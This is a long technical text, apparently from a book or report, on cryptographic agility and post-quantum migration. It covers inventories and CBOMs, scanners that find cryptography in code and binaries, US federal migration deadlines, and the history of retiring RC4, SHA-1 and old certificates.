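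For hardware like this, Barker and colleagues advise choosing the most conservative variant of each algorithm, based on the security the device will need over its lifetime. A 1024-bit RSA key built into a device in 2000 met NIST's minimum only until 2013, while a 2048-bit key would still meet it in 2026. Neither key would be safe from a large quantum computer, so a longer key is not enough if the whole type of algorithm fails.

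The hash-based signatures that McGrew suggested for long-lived products suit start-up code well. According to Rameshan and Messmer, a signature from one standard version, SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s, is 7,856 bytes long, compared with 64 for Ed25519. That size is a burden for a web server making thousands of connections a second, but it is usually manageable for a device that checks one signature each time it starts.

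Barker and colleagues suggest a cryptographic gateway, also called a "bump-in-the-wire", for old systems whose cryptography nobody can safely edit. Suppose the bank has a payments machine that can encrypt only with Triple DES, and the people who programmed it have left. The bank puts one gateway on the machine's network cable and another at the far end of the connection. The machine still sends Triple DES traffic, but the near gateway encrypts it again with a modern algorithm. The far gateway removes that layer and passes on the original traffic. The bank can then change algorithms and keys in the gateways without touching the payments machine.

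Some cloud systems use a similar arrangement from the start. A small program called a proxy runs beside each application and handles its encrypted connections, so engineers can update the cryptography in the proxies without changing the applications.

The gateways protect traffic only on the route between them. The cable from the payments machine to the near gateway still carries traffic encrypted only with Triple DES, so the bank should keep the machine and that gateway in the same locked room. The gateway also can't fix the machine's start-up check, and anyone who breaks into the gateway can see the Triple DES traffic without the modern layer of encryption.

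## How does an organisation find the cryptography it depends on?

The bank can put a gateway in front of its payments machine only if somebody knows the machine uses Triple DES. A large organisation may have thousands of such uses, and the people who chose the algorithms may have left. Other algorithms come with purchased software whose supplier never listed them. A cryptographic inventory records which algorithms, keys and certificates an organisation uses, where and for what purpose.

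### What to record

Young (2022), in *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, ordered US federal agencies to list the systems whose public-key cryptography a quantum computer could break. She was director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Agencies had to report each algorithm, its key length and its purpose, such as exchanging keys or signing. They also had to give each system's official identifier, importance, software supplier, operating system and host, describe its data, and say how long the data needed protection.

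That last item largely determines the order of work. If the bank must keep a customer's mortgage file secret until 2050, an eavesdropper who records it today has until then to break the key exchange. A login token that expires in ten minutes carries no such risk, so the bank can replace the token's signature algorithm later.

Under Young's rules, an algorithm counts as in use if the system could use it, even if only old clients request it. This seems right, because the FREAK attack exploited such an option.

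The list doesn't record whether an algorithm can be replaced, which is a serious gap. OMB later made it a principle of its strategy to identify, as early as possible, systems that can't support post-quantum algorithms. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) explains that one such system may also prevent the systems that have to communicate with it from moving. An inventory meant for agility also needs the name of someone who can authorise the change.

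### One entry in a cryptographic bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a company can search these lists for every product that contains the library. A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) similarly lists the cryptography a program uses.

CycloneDX is a standard format for both. *Cryptoscope* (2025) explains that version 1.6 added a component type for cryptographic assets, which can describe an algorithm, a certificate or a protocol. An entry can also list related material, such as keys, and the places in the code where a scanner found the asset. Here is an entry for an invented program with which the bank signs loan agreements:

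```
{
  "type": "cryptographic-asset",
  "name": "RSA-2048 with SHA-256",
  "supplier": { "name": "in-house" },
  "cryptoProperties": {
    "assetType": "algorithm",
    "algorithmProperties": {
      "primitive": "signature",
      "parameterSetIdentifier": "2048",
      "cryptoFunctions": ["sign"],
      "classicalSecurityLevel": 112,
      "nistQuantumSecurityLevel": 0
    },
    "oid": "1.2.840.113549.1.1.11"
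  },
  "evidence": {
    "occurrences": [
      { "location": "loans/sign.go", "line": 88 }
    ]
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "bank:purpose", "value": "sign loan agreements" },
    { "name": "bank:owner", "value": "head of lending systems" },
    { "name": "bank:protect-until", "value": "2051" },
    { "name": "bank:update", "value": "new release, est. 6 weeks" }
  ]
}
```

The "oid" is the object identifier that a certificate would carry for this algorithm. The two security levels mean that the algorithm has 112 bits of strength against ordinary computers and none against a quantum computer. A full bill of materials would list the private key and its certificate separately and link both to this entry.

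A scanner could fill in most of the entry, but only the bank's staff can supply the last four lines. These use a CycloneDX feature that lets organisations add their own named properties. The entry is urgent because, as they show, the signatures must stay convincing until 2051, long after NIST plans to end the use of 2048-bit RSA.

*Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (Näther and Hirsch, 2026) points out that CycloneDX defines how to describe an asset but not how to find it.

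### Searching source code

The simplest scanners search source code for text that suggests cryptography. *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing* (2026) describes one that first looks for 15 classes of pattern, covering algorithm names, library imports, function calls and keys written into the code. It initially gives each match a confidence of only 0.5. A line that mentions RSA might be a comment explaining why the programmer avoided it.

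Such a scanner also misses any algorithm that the code doesn't name. In the shorter version of the bank's encryption code, for example, the key specifies the algorithm, so a search for "AES" would find nothing. Good agile code is therefore harder to inventory from its source, and the bank has to look at its keys as well.

When Näther and Hirsch built a scanner for cryptography, they began with two categories: calls and settings that invoke cryptography, and structured files such as certificates. Secret values fitted neither, so they added a third category for keys and similar material. The scanner also has to open some files to classify them, because a file in the common PEM format may contain either a harmless certificate or a private key.

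They tested the scanner on an artificial collection of code in which they knew every use of cryptography. It got an F1 score of 0.75, a measure that combines the share of real uses found with the share of findings that are real. If all its findings were correct, that score would mean it missed 40% of the uses. It did better at judging weaknesses, correctly labelling 91% of those it should have.

The researchers then ran the scanner on ten working services. In under six minutes, it read 57,610 files and found 370 cryptographic assets, of which 52 were candidates for post-quantum replacement and six had known vulnerabilities. These results give the bank a far better start than having no inventory. However, Näther and Hirsch checked them against a list they had compiled by hand, which was not exhaustive, so nobody knows how many uses both the scanner and the researchers missed.

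Much of a program's cryptography is in libraries that its developers didn't write. A scanner can look up these libraries in a software bill of materials, but the bill may be incomplete. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) studied popular tools that generate such bills, including syft, trivy and Microsoft's sbom-tool. None recognised all the ways a component can enter a program, and different tools shared several gaps. A second tool may therefore miss what the first one missed.

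### Searching compiled programs

An organisation doesn't have the source code of most software it buys. Even when it does, the program the supplier shipped may differ from that code. A scanner can examine the compiled program instead. The easiest clues to the cryptography inside are the names of library functions, but suppliers normally strip these out before release. Many programs also contain their own copy of a cryptographic library, so there is no separate library file to recognise.

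The fixed numbers that an algorithm needs are much harder to remove. For two decades, tools have recognised AES by a table of bytes that every ordinary implementation contains. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (Bin Junaid, 2026) applies the idea to ML-KEM and ML-DSA with a tool called Kestrel.

ML-KEM multiplies polynomials using a table of 128 numbers, which are the remainders when powers of 17 are divided by 3329. The table begins 1, 1729, 2580. A compiler cannot change these numbers without making the program's results wrong. Some programs store each entry multiplied by 2285, again as a remainder, because this makes the arithmetic faster. Kestrel therefore looks for both versions and allows for tables in a different order.

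Kestrel identified the algorithms in all 128 of Bin Junaid's test cases, which covered four independent families of code compiled in several ways. He then searched 6,224 programs on a working Linux system. Twelve contained ML-KEM that no catalogue listed, including OpenSSH's key-exchange program and tools for managing containers. In the container tools, the algorithm had come with the programming language's standard components, and the people distributing the tools did not know it was there.

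Most discovery tools look for algorithms that organisations want to remove, such as RSA. This is enough for the current migration but not for agility. If someone broke ML-KEM, an organisation would need a list of the programs that contain it, and an inventory of RSA keys would not help. Young's inventory has the same limit because it covers only algorithms that a quantum computer could break.

Finding a cipher's table of constants in a program doesn't prove that the program uses it. RSA is harder to find this way because it is ordinary arithmetic on large numbers that come from the key. An engineer can also run the program and record its calls to cryptographic functions, but the record won't include calls from features that nobody used during the test.

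### Networks, keys and suppliers

Monitoring network traffic shows which algorithms machines agree to use. In a TLS 1.3 handshake, a monitor can read the cipher suite and the key exchange but not the certificate or the signature, which the server sends encrypted. Probing a server with one algorithm at a time shows what else it would accept. Cloudflare used this method to find post-quantum support that had never appeared in its traffic. Probes miss any machine they can't reach, and neither method finds the cipher that protects a stored file or the signature check in a card terminal's start-up code.

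Certificates are the easiest source, since each one identifies its algorithm and contains the public key. Key stores can be nearly as informative if the scanner has permission to read them, but they rarely record everything a key protects. Configuration files show the settings an administrator chose, but a program with its own cryptographic library may ignore them.

For the rest, the bank has to ask its suppliers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) expected agencies to have to do the same for software with embedded cryptography, and to keep track of the answers by hand (CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024)). A supplier's answer can also be wrong. Bin Junaid gives the example of a ransomware program called Kyber, one version of which uses ML-KEM, while another uses RSA despite claiming post-quantum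 protection. A tool like Kestrel could check such a claim about ML-KEM.

The methods are most useful together. In the sample entry, a source scan would find line 88, a check of the key store would confirm the 2048-bit length, and the lending team would have to say how long the bank needs the signatures. If their results conflict, the organisation should find out why.

### The US government's inventory

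Young set 4 May 2023 as the deadline for the first inventories and asked for a new one every year until 2035. National security systems were exempt. Agencies were to begin with their most sensitive systems, including any whose data would still be sensitive in 2035. A law enacted the month after Young's request (*6 U.S.C. § 1526*) required OMB to make every agency keep a current inventory.

An inventory of weak points would also help an attacker. Young therefore told agencies to submit only identifiers, without names that would show what a system did or where it was.

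CISA had a year to produce a strategy for automating the work and took 21 months. In its August 2024 strategy, CISA expected tools to help with only three of the nine required items: the algorithm's details, the software's supplier and the operating system. People would have to enter the rest. CISA also couldn't confirm whether the tools would detect cryptography inside custom software. NIST's migration project had by then published a draft plan for testing discovery tools, but agencies couldn't learn from the plan how much a tool would miss.

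OMB likewise kept the yearly manual inventory, because automated tools may not see all of an agency's network or work with all of its systems. For this inventory, someone had to find out what cryptography each piece of hardware and software used and record the details if the algorithm was vulnerable.

The inventories fed into a cost estimate of about $7.1 billion, in 2024 dollars, for moving the priority systems to post-quantum cryptography between 2025 and 2035. OMB reported the figure in July 2024 and called it a rough order of magnitude with a high level of uncertainty. It excludes national security systems. Much of the money would go on replacing systems that can't accept a new algorithm because they were built with the old one fixed in hardware or firmware, or without the capacity for a new one.

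### The deadlines of 2026

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It directs OMB to require agencies to use post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems by 31 December 2030, and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. It also orders work on a rule that would require certain contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

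Two days later OMB issued memorandum M-26-15, in which Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gave agencies 120 days to submit a migration plan. That made the plans due on 22 October. They had to cover five phases:

| Phase | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | Inventory, risk assessment and planning |
| 2 | 2027–2028 | Pilots and early migrations |
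| 3 | 2028–2030 | Post-quantum key exchange in priority systems |
| 4 | 2031 | Post-quantum signatures in priority systems |
| 5 | By 2035 | Remaining systems |

Priority now extends to systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, rather than 2035. Agencies also have to support TLS 1.3 or a successor by 2 January 2030. The 2024 cost estimate spread the work over a decade, so these dates probably bring much of the spending forward.

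Vought calls manual methods "often insufficient" and wants agencies to automate the inventory where they can. Source-code scanners, network scanners and software bills of materials should all feed a central CBOM for the whole agency. This design is sound, but the executive order gives CISA 270 days, until 19 March 2027, to publish the minimum contents of a CBOM, and agencies had to submit their plans five months before that deadline. Those that have already chosen a format may have to convert their data.

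Agencies were due to have submitted four yearly inventories by May 2026. Yet that month FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that, in experts' view, many agencies couldn't say with confidence what cryptography protected their systems. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* reports that large departments generally have more resources for finding their cryptography, while smaller agencies often lack staff, money and technical expertise. An inventory also goes out of date with every software update, so an agency needs staff to keep it current.

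### Rating an organisation

In Phases 3 and 4 of his memorandum, Vought also tells agencies to ensure that all systems are "cryptographically agile". He recommends ways to achieve this, such as selecting algorithms in configuration files, but gives no test for whether a system qualifies. Several researchers have tried to develop one.

Barker and colleagues adapted four tiers from NIST's general framework for managing cybersecurity:

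- **Tier 1, Partial.** Each team chooses its own cryptography case by case, and the organisation has no formal policy.
- **Tier 2, Risk-Informed.** Management has approved a policy, but not everyone follows it. The organisation is using inventories to plan its cryptography.
- **Tier 3, Repeatable.** The policy is part of risk management. Automated tools find and fix problems, and staff continuously test their ability to make changes.
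- **Tier 4, Adaptive.** Executives receive measurements of agility and consider it whenever they change the organisation's goals.

Barker and colleagues offer the tiers as an example for organisations to adapt, since no single model suits all of them. The tiers mostly describe management, so the bank might have a policy, training and good tools and still own a payments machine that staff are afraid to change. The paper also suggests tracking the time, cost and ease of migration, which is closer to what its definition of agility requires.

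The Crypto-Agility Maturity Model, which Julian Hohm and two colleagues published in 2023, groups 25 requirements into four levels, from "possible" to "sophisticated". A system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it, and systems where agility is impossible are at level 0. *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* (2026) calls the model the only peer-reviewed one of its kind and suggests that government contracts may one day require a particular level. It would then be very important for different assessors to give the same system the same rating.

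The evaluation first compared the model with published principles for designing maturity models. The model met some of them, such as defining its levels and documenting its development. But it didn't clearly define what kinds of system it applied to or who should use it, and its tests for meeting a requirement were vague. For instance, one requirement is an "in-depth understanding" of the system, but the model doesn't define how deep that understanding must be.

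Four researchers then separately applied the model to a deliberately simple case, an internal web server that employees reach over TLS with an up-to-date browser. Each judged whether the organisation could have met each requirement, and the four then discussed their answers until they agreed. For the server and browser together, all four had initially given the agreed answer on 15 of the 25 requirements. Only one had done so on the requirement for security, and none had on interoperability between systems.

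Some of the requirements also seemed wrong. One calls for opportunistic security, which uses the best protection available and may therefore accept a weak algorithm or none. In two pairs of requirements, each depended on the other, so neither could be met first. Using TLS automatically satisfied several requirements, including the one for an inventory. The researchers concluded that the organisation could meet every requirement up to level 3, called "practised", although they did not replace an algorithm during the exercise.

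The test was small, with four people and one web server, and the researchers warn that their agreement figures are only illustrative. But if specialists disagree about one server, assessors will probably disagree more about a bank's systems.

### Rating the code

Rameshan and Messmer avoid a single overall level. Their framework rates a cryptographic interface from 0 to 4 on each of seven dimensions. They read the documentation of their six interfaces, along with the source code where it was available, and gave each the highest level whose conditions it fully met. Here are six of the dimensions for Google's Tink and for Vault Transit, a service from HashiCorp that encrypts and signs data for other programs:

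| Dimension | Tink | Vault Transit |
|---|---|---|
| Using a key without naming an algorithm | 4 | 2 |
| Creating a key without naming an algorithm | 1 | 1 |
| Independence from one provider | 0 | 3 |
| Control by someone other than the programmer | 0 | 2 |
| Moving to a new algorithm | 2 | 1 |
| Moving keys to a new provider | 0 | 1 |

The seventh dimension covers where the choices are stored, from the source code at level 0 to a system that infers them at level 4. Tink is better if the bank expects to change ciphers, and Vault Transit is better if it expects to move its keys to different hardware, so a single agility score would not show how they differ.

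Besides the two limitations in creating and converting keys, Rameshan and Messmer found that no interface lets an organisation choose algorithms by policy. Amazon's key service partly allows this, since an administrator can restrict which types of key each user may create. But like Red Hat's system-wide policy, such a restriction can't supply a substitute for what it forbids.

Rameshan and Messmer also compare how the least and most agile interfaces would handle a change from ECDSA to ML-DSA. With the least agile interface, programmers would have to find and edit every place that creates a key, adjust the signing settings, create new keys, sign existing data again and retire the old keys. With the most agile one, an administrator would change a policy and run a command that gives each key a successor under the new algorithm. None of the six interfaces reaches that level. The comparison is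 plausible, but they based it on reasoning about the designs and did not time any migrations.

### What a rehearsal adds

A rating can cover the whole organisation, including systems too important to experiment on. It can also reveal problems that a technical trial would not, such as a machine with no owner or a supplier with no duty to provide updates.

Rehearsing a replacement shows whether a particular change works and how long it takes. Suppose the bank switches a copy of its loan-signing program to ML-DSA. The signatures grow from 256 bytes to at least 2,420, and the trial fails because a database in another system has room for only 256. An assessor could easily have given the program full marks, since the fault lies outside it. TLS would also have earned a good rating for its design, yet some servers dropped connections that offered the version number for TLS 1.3.

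A rehearsal tests only the change that people tried, with the software and partners they had that day. A successful switch to ML-DSA wouldn't show that the bank could replace AES. Staff who have prepared for an exercise may also work faster than they would in an emergency with several systems failing at once.

The US plans include both kinds of evidence. OMB says that testing in real-world environments is the best way to identify systems that can't migrate, and the executive order requires NIST to complete a pilot migration on some of its own systems by the end of 2027. The bank could run a pilot on its loan-signing program and then replace the six-week estimate in its inventory with the time the change actually took.

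## Why do weak algorithms stay in use after a replacement exists?

Suppose the bank has found every server that accepts an old cipher and has rehearsed the switch to a new one successfully. Its administrators can easily add the new cipher, because the servers will still use the old one with any browser that lacks the new one. Turning the old cipher off is harder, because customers whose browsers support nothing better lose access to their accounts. Housley considers it straightforward to specify a better algorithm, but points out that nobody has complete information about who has installed it. Anyone who removes the old algorithm is therefore partly guessing what will break.

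### 50,000 failed connections a day

Say the bank handles 10 million connections a day, and 0.5% of its customers' browsers and apps lack the new cipher. If these connect as often as the rest, removing the old cipher breaks

10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 connections a day.

The other 9,950,000 connections already use the new cipher. Removing the old cipher gives those customers some protection, because an attacker can no longer try to force their connections back to it. They don't notice this benefit, whereas the customers who can't log in see the problem at once and phone the bank.

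Adam Langley writes in ImperialViolet that "blame attaches to the last thing that changed". He gave the 2016 workshop the example of a Chrome update that triggers a fault in a bank's website. Customers blame Chrome, even though the bank's programmers made the mistake and Google meant the update to protect people. An administrator who turns off a weak cipher likewise risks being blamed for whatever stops working. Leaving the cipher on may never bring a complaint, because an attack might not come for years, if at all.

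Even an algorithm with very few users can be hard to remove. According to the National Academies, Langley said that when a change affects only about 0.1% of traffic, "we just break things". For the bank, that would be 10,000 connections a day. But Google once disabled an old version of some software that televisions used, which affected about 0.001% of users. After complaints, it postponed the change and gave the manufacturer a deadline. If the share of outdated browsers and apps halves every year, the bank has to wait 2.3 years for the share to fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, and nine years for it to fall to 0.001%.

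The share may not fall that steadily. Langley observed that companies launch new products with algorithms close to retirement because those algorithms still work, and expect the products to last for years. Google requires the newest algorithms in devices it certifies, but most devices that connect to its services are never certified. Matthew Green said at the workshop that his team wanted everyone to stop using Diffie-Hellman key exchange with 512-bit primes, but Apple, Google and others found from scans that removing it would break 3% of the internet, including many devices that nobody could upgrade.

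The people who lose access are often the poorest users, who keep old devices longest. Eric Grosse of Google said that SSL 2.0, from the 1990s, survived in Asia partly because cheap phones used it for online banking. Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested compensation, like the US programme that pays people injured by vaccines. Langley thought subsidies for new devices could make removal much easier, though he didn't know how they could win political support. The idea addresses the problem that a few people bear the burden of a change that benefits everybody.

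### RC4 in web browsers

Ron Rivest designed the cipher RC4 in 1987. According to Mozilla's *Deprecating the RC4 Cipher* (2015), researchers knew by 1995 that its output was slightly biased. Some byte values turn up more often than they should, so an attacker who sees the same secret encrypted many times can gradually work it out. Web servers used RC4 anyway because it was fast. It gained users in 2011, when an attack called BEAST exploited the way TLS used other ciphers. RC4 was immune, so many operators used the protocol's agility to switch to it, although it was an older and weaker algorithm.

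According to Microsoft (2015), attackers could by then break RC4 within hours or days. Microsoft had been advising operators to remove it since 2013, and the IETF prohibited it in TLS in February 2015. An IETF standard doesn't change software already running, but that same month Mozilla released a version of Firefox that tried secure ciphers first and retried with RC4 only if the server accepted nothing else. Within weeks, RC4's share of Firefox's TLS connections fell from about 27% to less than 0.5%. Nearly all the servers that had been using RC4 supported a better cipher but had chosen RC4 anyway. Anyone who used RC4's share of connections to estimate how much disruption its removal would cause would have overestimated it more than fiftyfold.

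Mozilla couldn't keep retrying connections with RC4 forever. As Microsoft explained about its own browsers, such a retry usually follows an innocent error, but the browser can't tell such an error from an attack. On 1 September 2015, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would all disable RC4 early in 2016. Firefox's date was 26 January.

*Intent to ship* (Barnes, 2015), a plan sent to Firefox's developers, reports that RC4 was down to about 0.08% of connections, but 820 of the 211,000 websites Mozilla had tested (0.4%) still required it. In Chrome, RC4's share of connections was 0.13%. SecurityWeek quotes Langley as saying that the operators could very likely fix their servers by changing a setting.

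Daniel Holbert replied to Barnes that he had been unable to check in for some flights because the American Airlines and US Airways sites required RC4, which his test version of Firefox blocked. People had reported both sites six months earlier, but he knew of no attempt to contact the airlines except his own tweet. He accepted that few people visited these sites on a given day, but those who did needed them to work. He feared that if other browser makers delayed blocking RC4, Firefox would become known as the browser that people couldn't use to check in.

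Browser makers can avoid most of the risk of losing users if they agree on a date to drop a weak algorithm. If only one browser refuses RC4, a user who can't open an airline's website tries another browser, finds that it works and concludes that the first is faulty. The website itself appears broken if all browsers refuse RC4 within a few weeks, and the airline can repair it. Housley recommends that organisations with enough influence coordinate the end of an algorithm in this way.

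On the server side, Cloudflare waited until RC4 use was far below Langley's 0.1%. Its *End of the road for RC4* explains that the company turned the cipher off when about one request in 100 million used it. At that rate, the bank would lose one connection every ten days. About 80% of the remaining RC4 requests came from old phones and Windows XP. Some came from computers with up-to-date browsers, because software that intercepted their traffic used RC4.

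### RC4 in Windows logins

RC4 lasted ten years longer inside many companies, in Kerberos, the protocol that Windows networks use for logins. Suppose an employee of the bank wants to open a file on a server. Her computer requests a ticket to that server from the domain controller, which holds the records of all accounts. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key made from the password of the file server's account, so that only the file server can read it. Her computer sends the ticket to the file server, which gives her access.

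Any employee can request such a ticket, and so can an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop. The attacker copies the ticket to his own machines and guesses the file server's password until one guess decrypts the ticket. This attack is called Kerberoasting. RC4 makes it much faster, because Windows derives an RC4 key from the password with a single fast hash but uses thousands of repeated hash calculations to derive an AES key.

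Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) notes that every version of Windows since Windows Server 2008 has supported AES in Kerberos. TechSpot reports that Microsoft's developers had been working to remove RC4 for more than a decade. It also reports that Steve Syfuhs of Microsoft described how hard it was to remove an algorithm included in every version of Windows from the past 25 years.

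Kerberos can choose between ciphers, as TLS can, but it chooses with less information. A browser and a web server talk to each other directly, and each connection reveals what both of them support. The domain controller has to pick a cipher that the file server can decrypt, and the file server takes no part in that exchange. The domain controller relies on the account's record instead, and many records were incomplete. Elanor92 (2026), in *What Changed in RC4 with the January 2026 Windows Update*, an article by a Microsoft employee, describes two common gaps:

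- **No list of ciphers.** If the administrator had left this setting blank, the domain controller used a default that included RC4.
- **No AES key.** Windows makes an account's keys when someone sets its password. If nobody had changed the password since the network began to support AES, the account had only an RC4 key.

Resetting the password creates the missing key, but an administrator may have typed a service account's password into several programs years ago, and any program she forgets to update will stop working. Devices that don't run Windows often keep a copy of their key in a file. If that file contains only the RC4 key, the device can't read an AES ticket even though the domain controller can issue one.

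The main technical difference between Kerberos and TLS seems to be that Kerberos depends on stored keys. Its cipher key comes from a password that may be 15 years old. TLS makes new cipher keys for every connection, so a web server can move from RC4 to AES without a new certificate.

Mozilla and Microsoft also had different incentives. Mozilla could count RC4 connections across all its users and test 211,000 public websites, whereas most Windows logins take place on private networks. Microsoft also had no competitors with which to agree on a shutoff date. If it broke logins, whole companies might be unable to work, and they would know Microsoft was responsible.

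In December 2025 Microsoft announced that it would change the default by mid-2026. It published scripts for finding accounts that relied on RC4, and an email address for people whose devices still needed it. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) sets out the timetable:

| 2026 update | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Domain controllers log a warning when a request depends on the old default |
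| 14 April | Accounts with a blank setting get AES only, but administrators can go back to warnings |
| July | Administrators can no longer go back |

The warnings covered only problems that a domain controller could detect. A device that couldn't read AES tickets triggered no warning, and Microsoft conceded that it had limited visibility into why such devices might fail. Owners had to test these devices or wait for a failed login.

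The July update took effect as planned, and Microsoft warned in *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) that logins might fail at organisations still dependent on RC4. But administrators can still explicitly permit RC4 for one account or as the default for a whole domain. The updates did not change domain-wide defaults that already permitted it. The domain controller logs a warning each time it starts, and Microsoft does not plan to turn that warning into an error.

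Microsoft took 18 years after the introduction of AES to stop using RC4 by default, and it still has not removed the cipher. But the change addresses the main reason RC4 survived, which is that systems used it without anyone deciding to. An organisation that uses RC4 now has to accept the risk explicitly by enabling the cipher in its settings. Firefox made a similar compromise in 2016, when it disabled RC4 by default but let users turn it back on.

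### The five years that SHA-256 took

SHA-256, the successor to SHA-1, took more than five years to be adopted, mostly because it first had to reach people's machines. When browsers dropped RC4, by contrast, nearly every web server already had AES as a replacement.

Housley attributes much of the delay in moving to SHA-256 to ordinary release cycles. Many suppliers put SHA-256 in their next product instead of adding it to the current one. Customers then had to install the new release, and administrators had to change a setting. If a supplier releases a new version every two years, customers take another two years to install it, and administrators wait one more year to change the setting, the switch takes five years even though nobody was unusually slow. For many consumer devices, the owners had trouble finding new firmware, or the manufacturer never produced any.

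Certification also slows replacement, because devices in health care and other safety-critical settings often need approval before a changed version can be used. Industrial control systems may go many years between upgrades. Housley therefore wants work on a replacement to begin as soon as a practically exploitable flaw is known, since every later step also takes time.

Suppliers also waited for each other. Infrastructure providers refused to switch until all their potential clients could use SHA-256, and a company that makes client software has little reason to hurry while no server requires the new algorithm. Negotiation avoids this deadlock for ciphers, because each side can add a new cipher without waiting for the other. Langley, who called the effort to end SHA-1 in certificates "a gruesome fight", notes that certificates and encrypted email couldn't negotiate. A certificate authority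 signed a certificate once, with one algorithm, and every browser that visited the site had to be able to check it.

Certificates can also last a long time. A certificate authority normally keeps the private key for its root certificate locked away and uses it to sign an intermediate certificate, which it uses to sign its customers' certificates. Housley writes that people often expect the signature on an intermediate certificate to last for decades. If browsers stop accepting the algorithm behind that signature, they reject every certificate below it, including those of websites whose operators did nothing wrong. Replacing the root takes time too, because the new one has to reach the list of trusted authorities in each browser and device. Langley told the workshop that it typically took about a decade to retire an algorithm from certificates, citing SHA-1, the older hash function MD5 and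 1024-bit RSA as examples.

Some measures shorten the wait by changing who gets the blame. By 2015 several browsers displayed a warning when a website used an outdated algorithm. The site still worked, but its customers began to ask the operator for better security, which gave the operator a reason to act before anything broke. Another approach is to reward upgrading. The designers of HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web pages, allowed it only with modern cipher suites. Langley reported that this caused significant configuration problems, and he was later unsure whether it had been a good idea.

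### The rapid spread of post-quantum key exchange

Post-quantum key exchange spread much faster than SHA-256. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) put its share of the human traffic that reaches Cloudflare at under 3% at the start of 2024 and over 60% in February 2026. InfoQ (2025) gives the share in between, at the start of 2025, as 29%. Fewer of the origin servers behind Cloudflare supported it:

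| Date | Human traffic using it | Origin servers supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Under 3% | About 0.5% |
| Start of 2025 | 29% | Under 1% |
| October 2025 | Just over 50% | 3.7% |
| February 2026 | Over 60% | About 10% |

The last figure for origin servers covers only those that can use TLS 1.3, so part of the rise since October may come from a different way of counting. By September 2026, about a third of scanned domains were getting a post-quantum key share first. This figure counts domains rather than servers, but it also suggests rapid growth.

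The gap between the columns mostly reflects how many people had to act. Cloudflare turned on the post-quantum method for nearly all its customers' websites in October 2022, so from then on the share of traffic using it depended on a few makers of browsers and operating systems. Chrome turned it on for desktop computers in March 2024, Firefox for desktop and Chrome for Android followed in November, and Apple began doing so in its new operating systems in autumn 2025. Most people's browsers update themselves, so users didn't have to do anything. The most serious delay came earlier, from servers and network devices that failed when they received the method's longer first message.

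Origin servers belong to many operators, each with its own software and habits. Support among these servers began to rise in 2025, when OpenSSL and other widely used libraries turned the method on by default, so operators got it with a routine upgrade. Servers that the public can reach directly were further ahead. Jan Schaumann, who regularly scans the 100,000 most popular domains, found in September 2025 that 39% supported it, up from 28% six months earlier.

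As part of its post-quantum migration, Cloudflare asked every engineering team in 2023 to stop its work, list the internal connections its products relied on, and upgrade them. This was by far the largest job in the migration. Many teams found that a software update had already upgraded their connections, but confirming this could take quite some time. At the end of 2025, some internal connections still needed upgrading.

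This success came from adding a new method without removing the older one, X25519, which servers still accept from any browser that offers nothing better. If Cloudflare had refused X25519 in February 2026, up to 40% of requests from people would have failed. For the bank, the same share would be 4 million connections a day.

With key exchange, however, adding the new method brings most of the benefit. Once a customer's browser and the bank's server use the post-quantum hybrid, an eavesdropper who records their traffic can't decrypt it later with a quantum computer, even though other customers still use X25519. To force that connection back to X25519, an attacker would have to forge the server's signature during the handshake, and no one has a quantum computer that can do so yet.

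### Why signatures are further behind

Post-quantum signatures don't have this advantage. As with Cloudflare's origin servers, a post-quantum certificate is little use against an attacker with a quantum computer while the other side still accepts the old kind. Post-quantum signatures therefore don't protect anyone from that attacker until support for the old certificates is removed, which is the difficult step.

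Adding post-quantum certificates is only the first step in replacing the old ones, and in October 2025 no public website used one. Certificate authorities keep their private keys in special hardware. Its makers have to add the new algorithms, auditors then have to check it, and the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on certificate rules, has to approve the algorithms. After that, each website operator needs two certificates, one for new browsers and one for old ones, and some server software can't be configured to use both. Cloudflare expected the first post-quantum certificates in 2026, but thought it unlikely that all browsers would trust them before 2027.

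The standards also took longer than expected. A private key for the signature algorithm ML-DSA can be a 32-byte seed or an expanded version several kilobytes long. Almost everyone at the IETF preferred the seed, but some suppliers had already created keys and thrown the seeds away before the standard for ML-DSA certificates was finished. To accommodate those keys, the IETF allowed the seed, the expanded key, or both. Settling this and one other choice took almost a year.

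The greatest obstacle is size. On a first visit to Cloudflare's own website, the server sends five signatures and two public keys. Three of the signatures link the website to a root that the browser trusts and prove that the server holds its private key. The other two are receipts from public logs, which record every certificate so that people can spot false ones. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, has signatures of 2,420 bytes and public keys of 1,312 bytes, so the total is

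5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes.

With ECDSA, the same seven items take about 450 bytes. The post-quantum key exchange adds about 2,300 bytes, counting both directions, and Chrome's developers found that even this made the TLS handshake 4% slower. They want to keep the slowdown below 10%. In a 2021 experiment with artificially long certificates, Cloudflare estimated that an extra 9,000 bytes would slow the handshake by about 15%. Some browsers and network devices also failed when the certificates totalled more than about 10,000 bytes.

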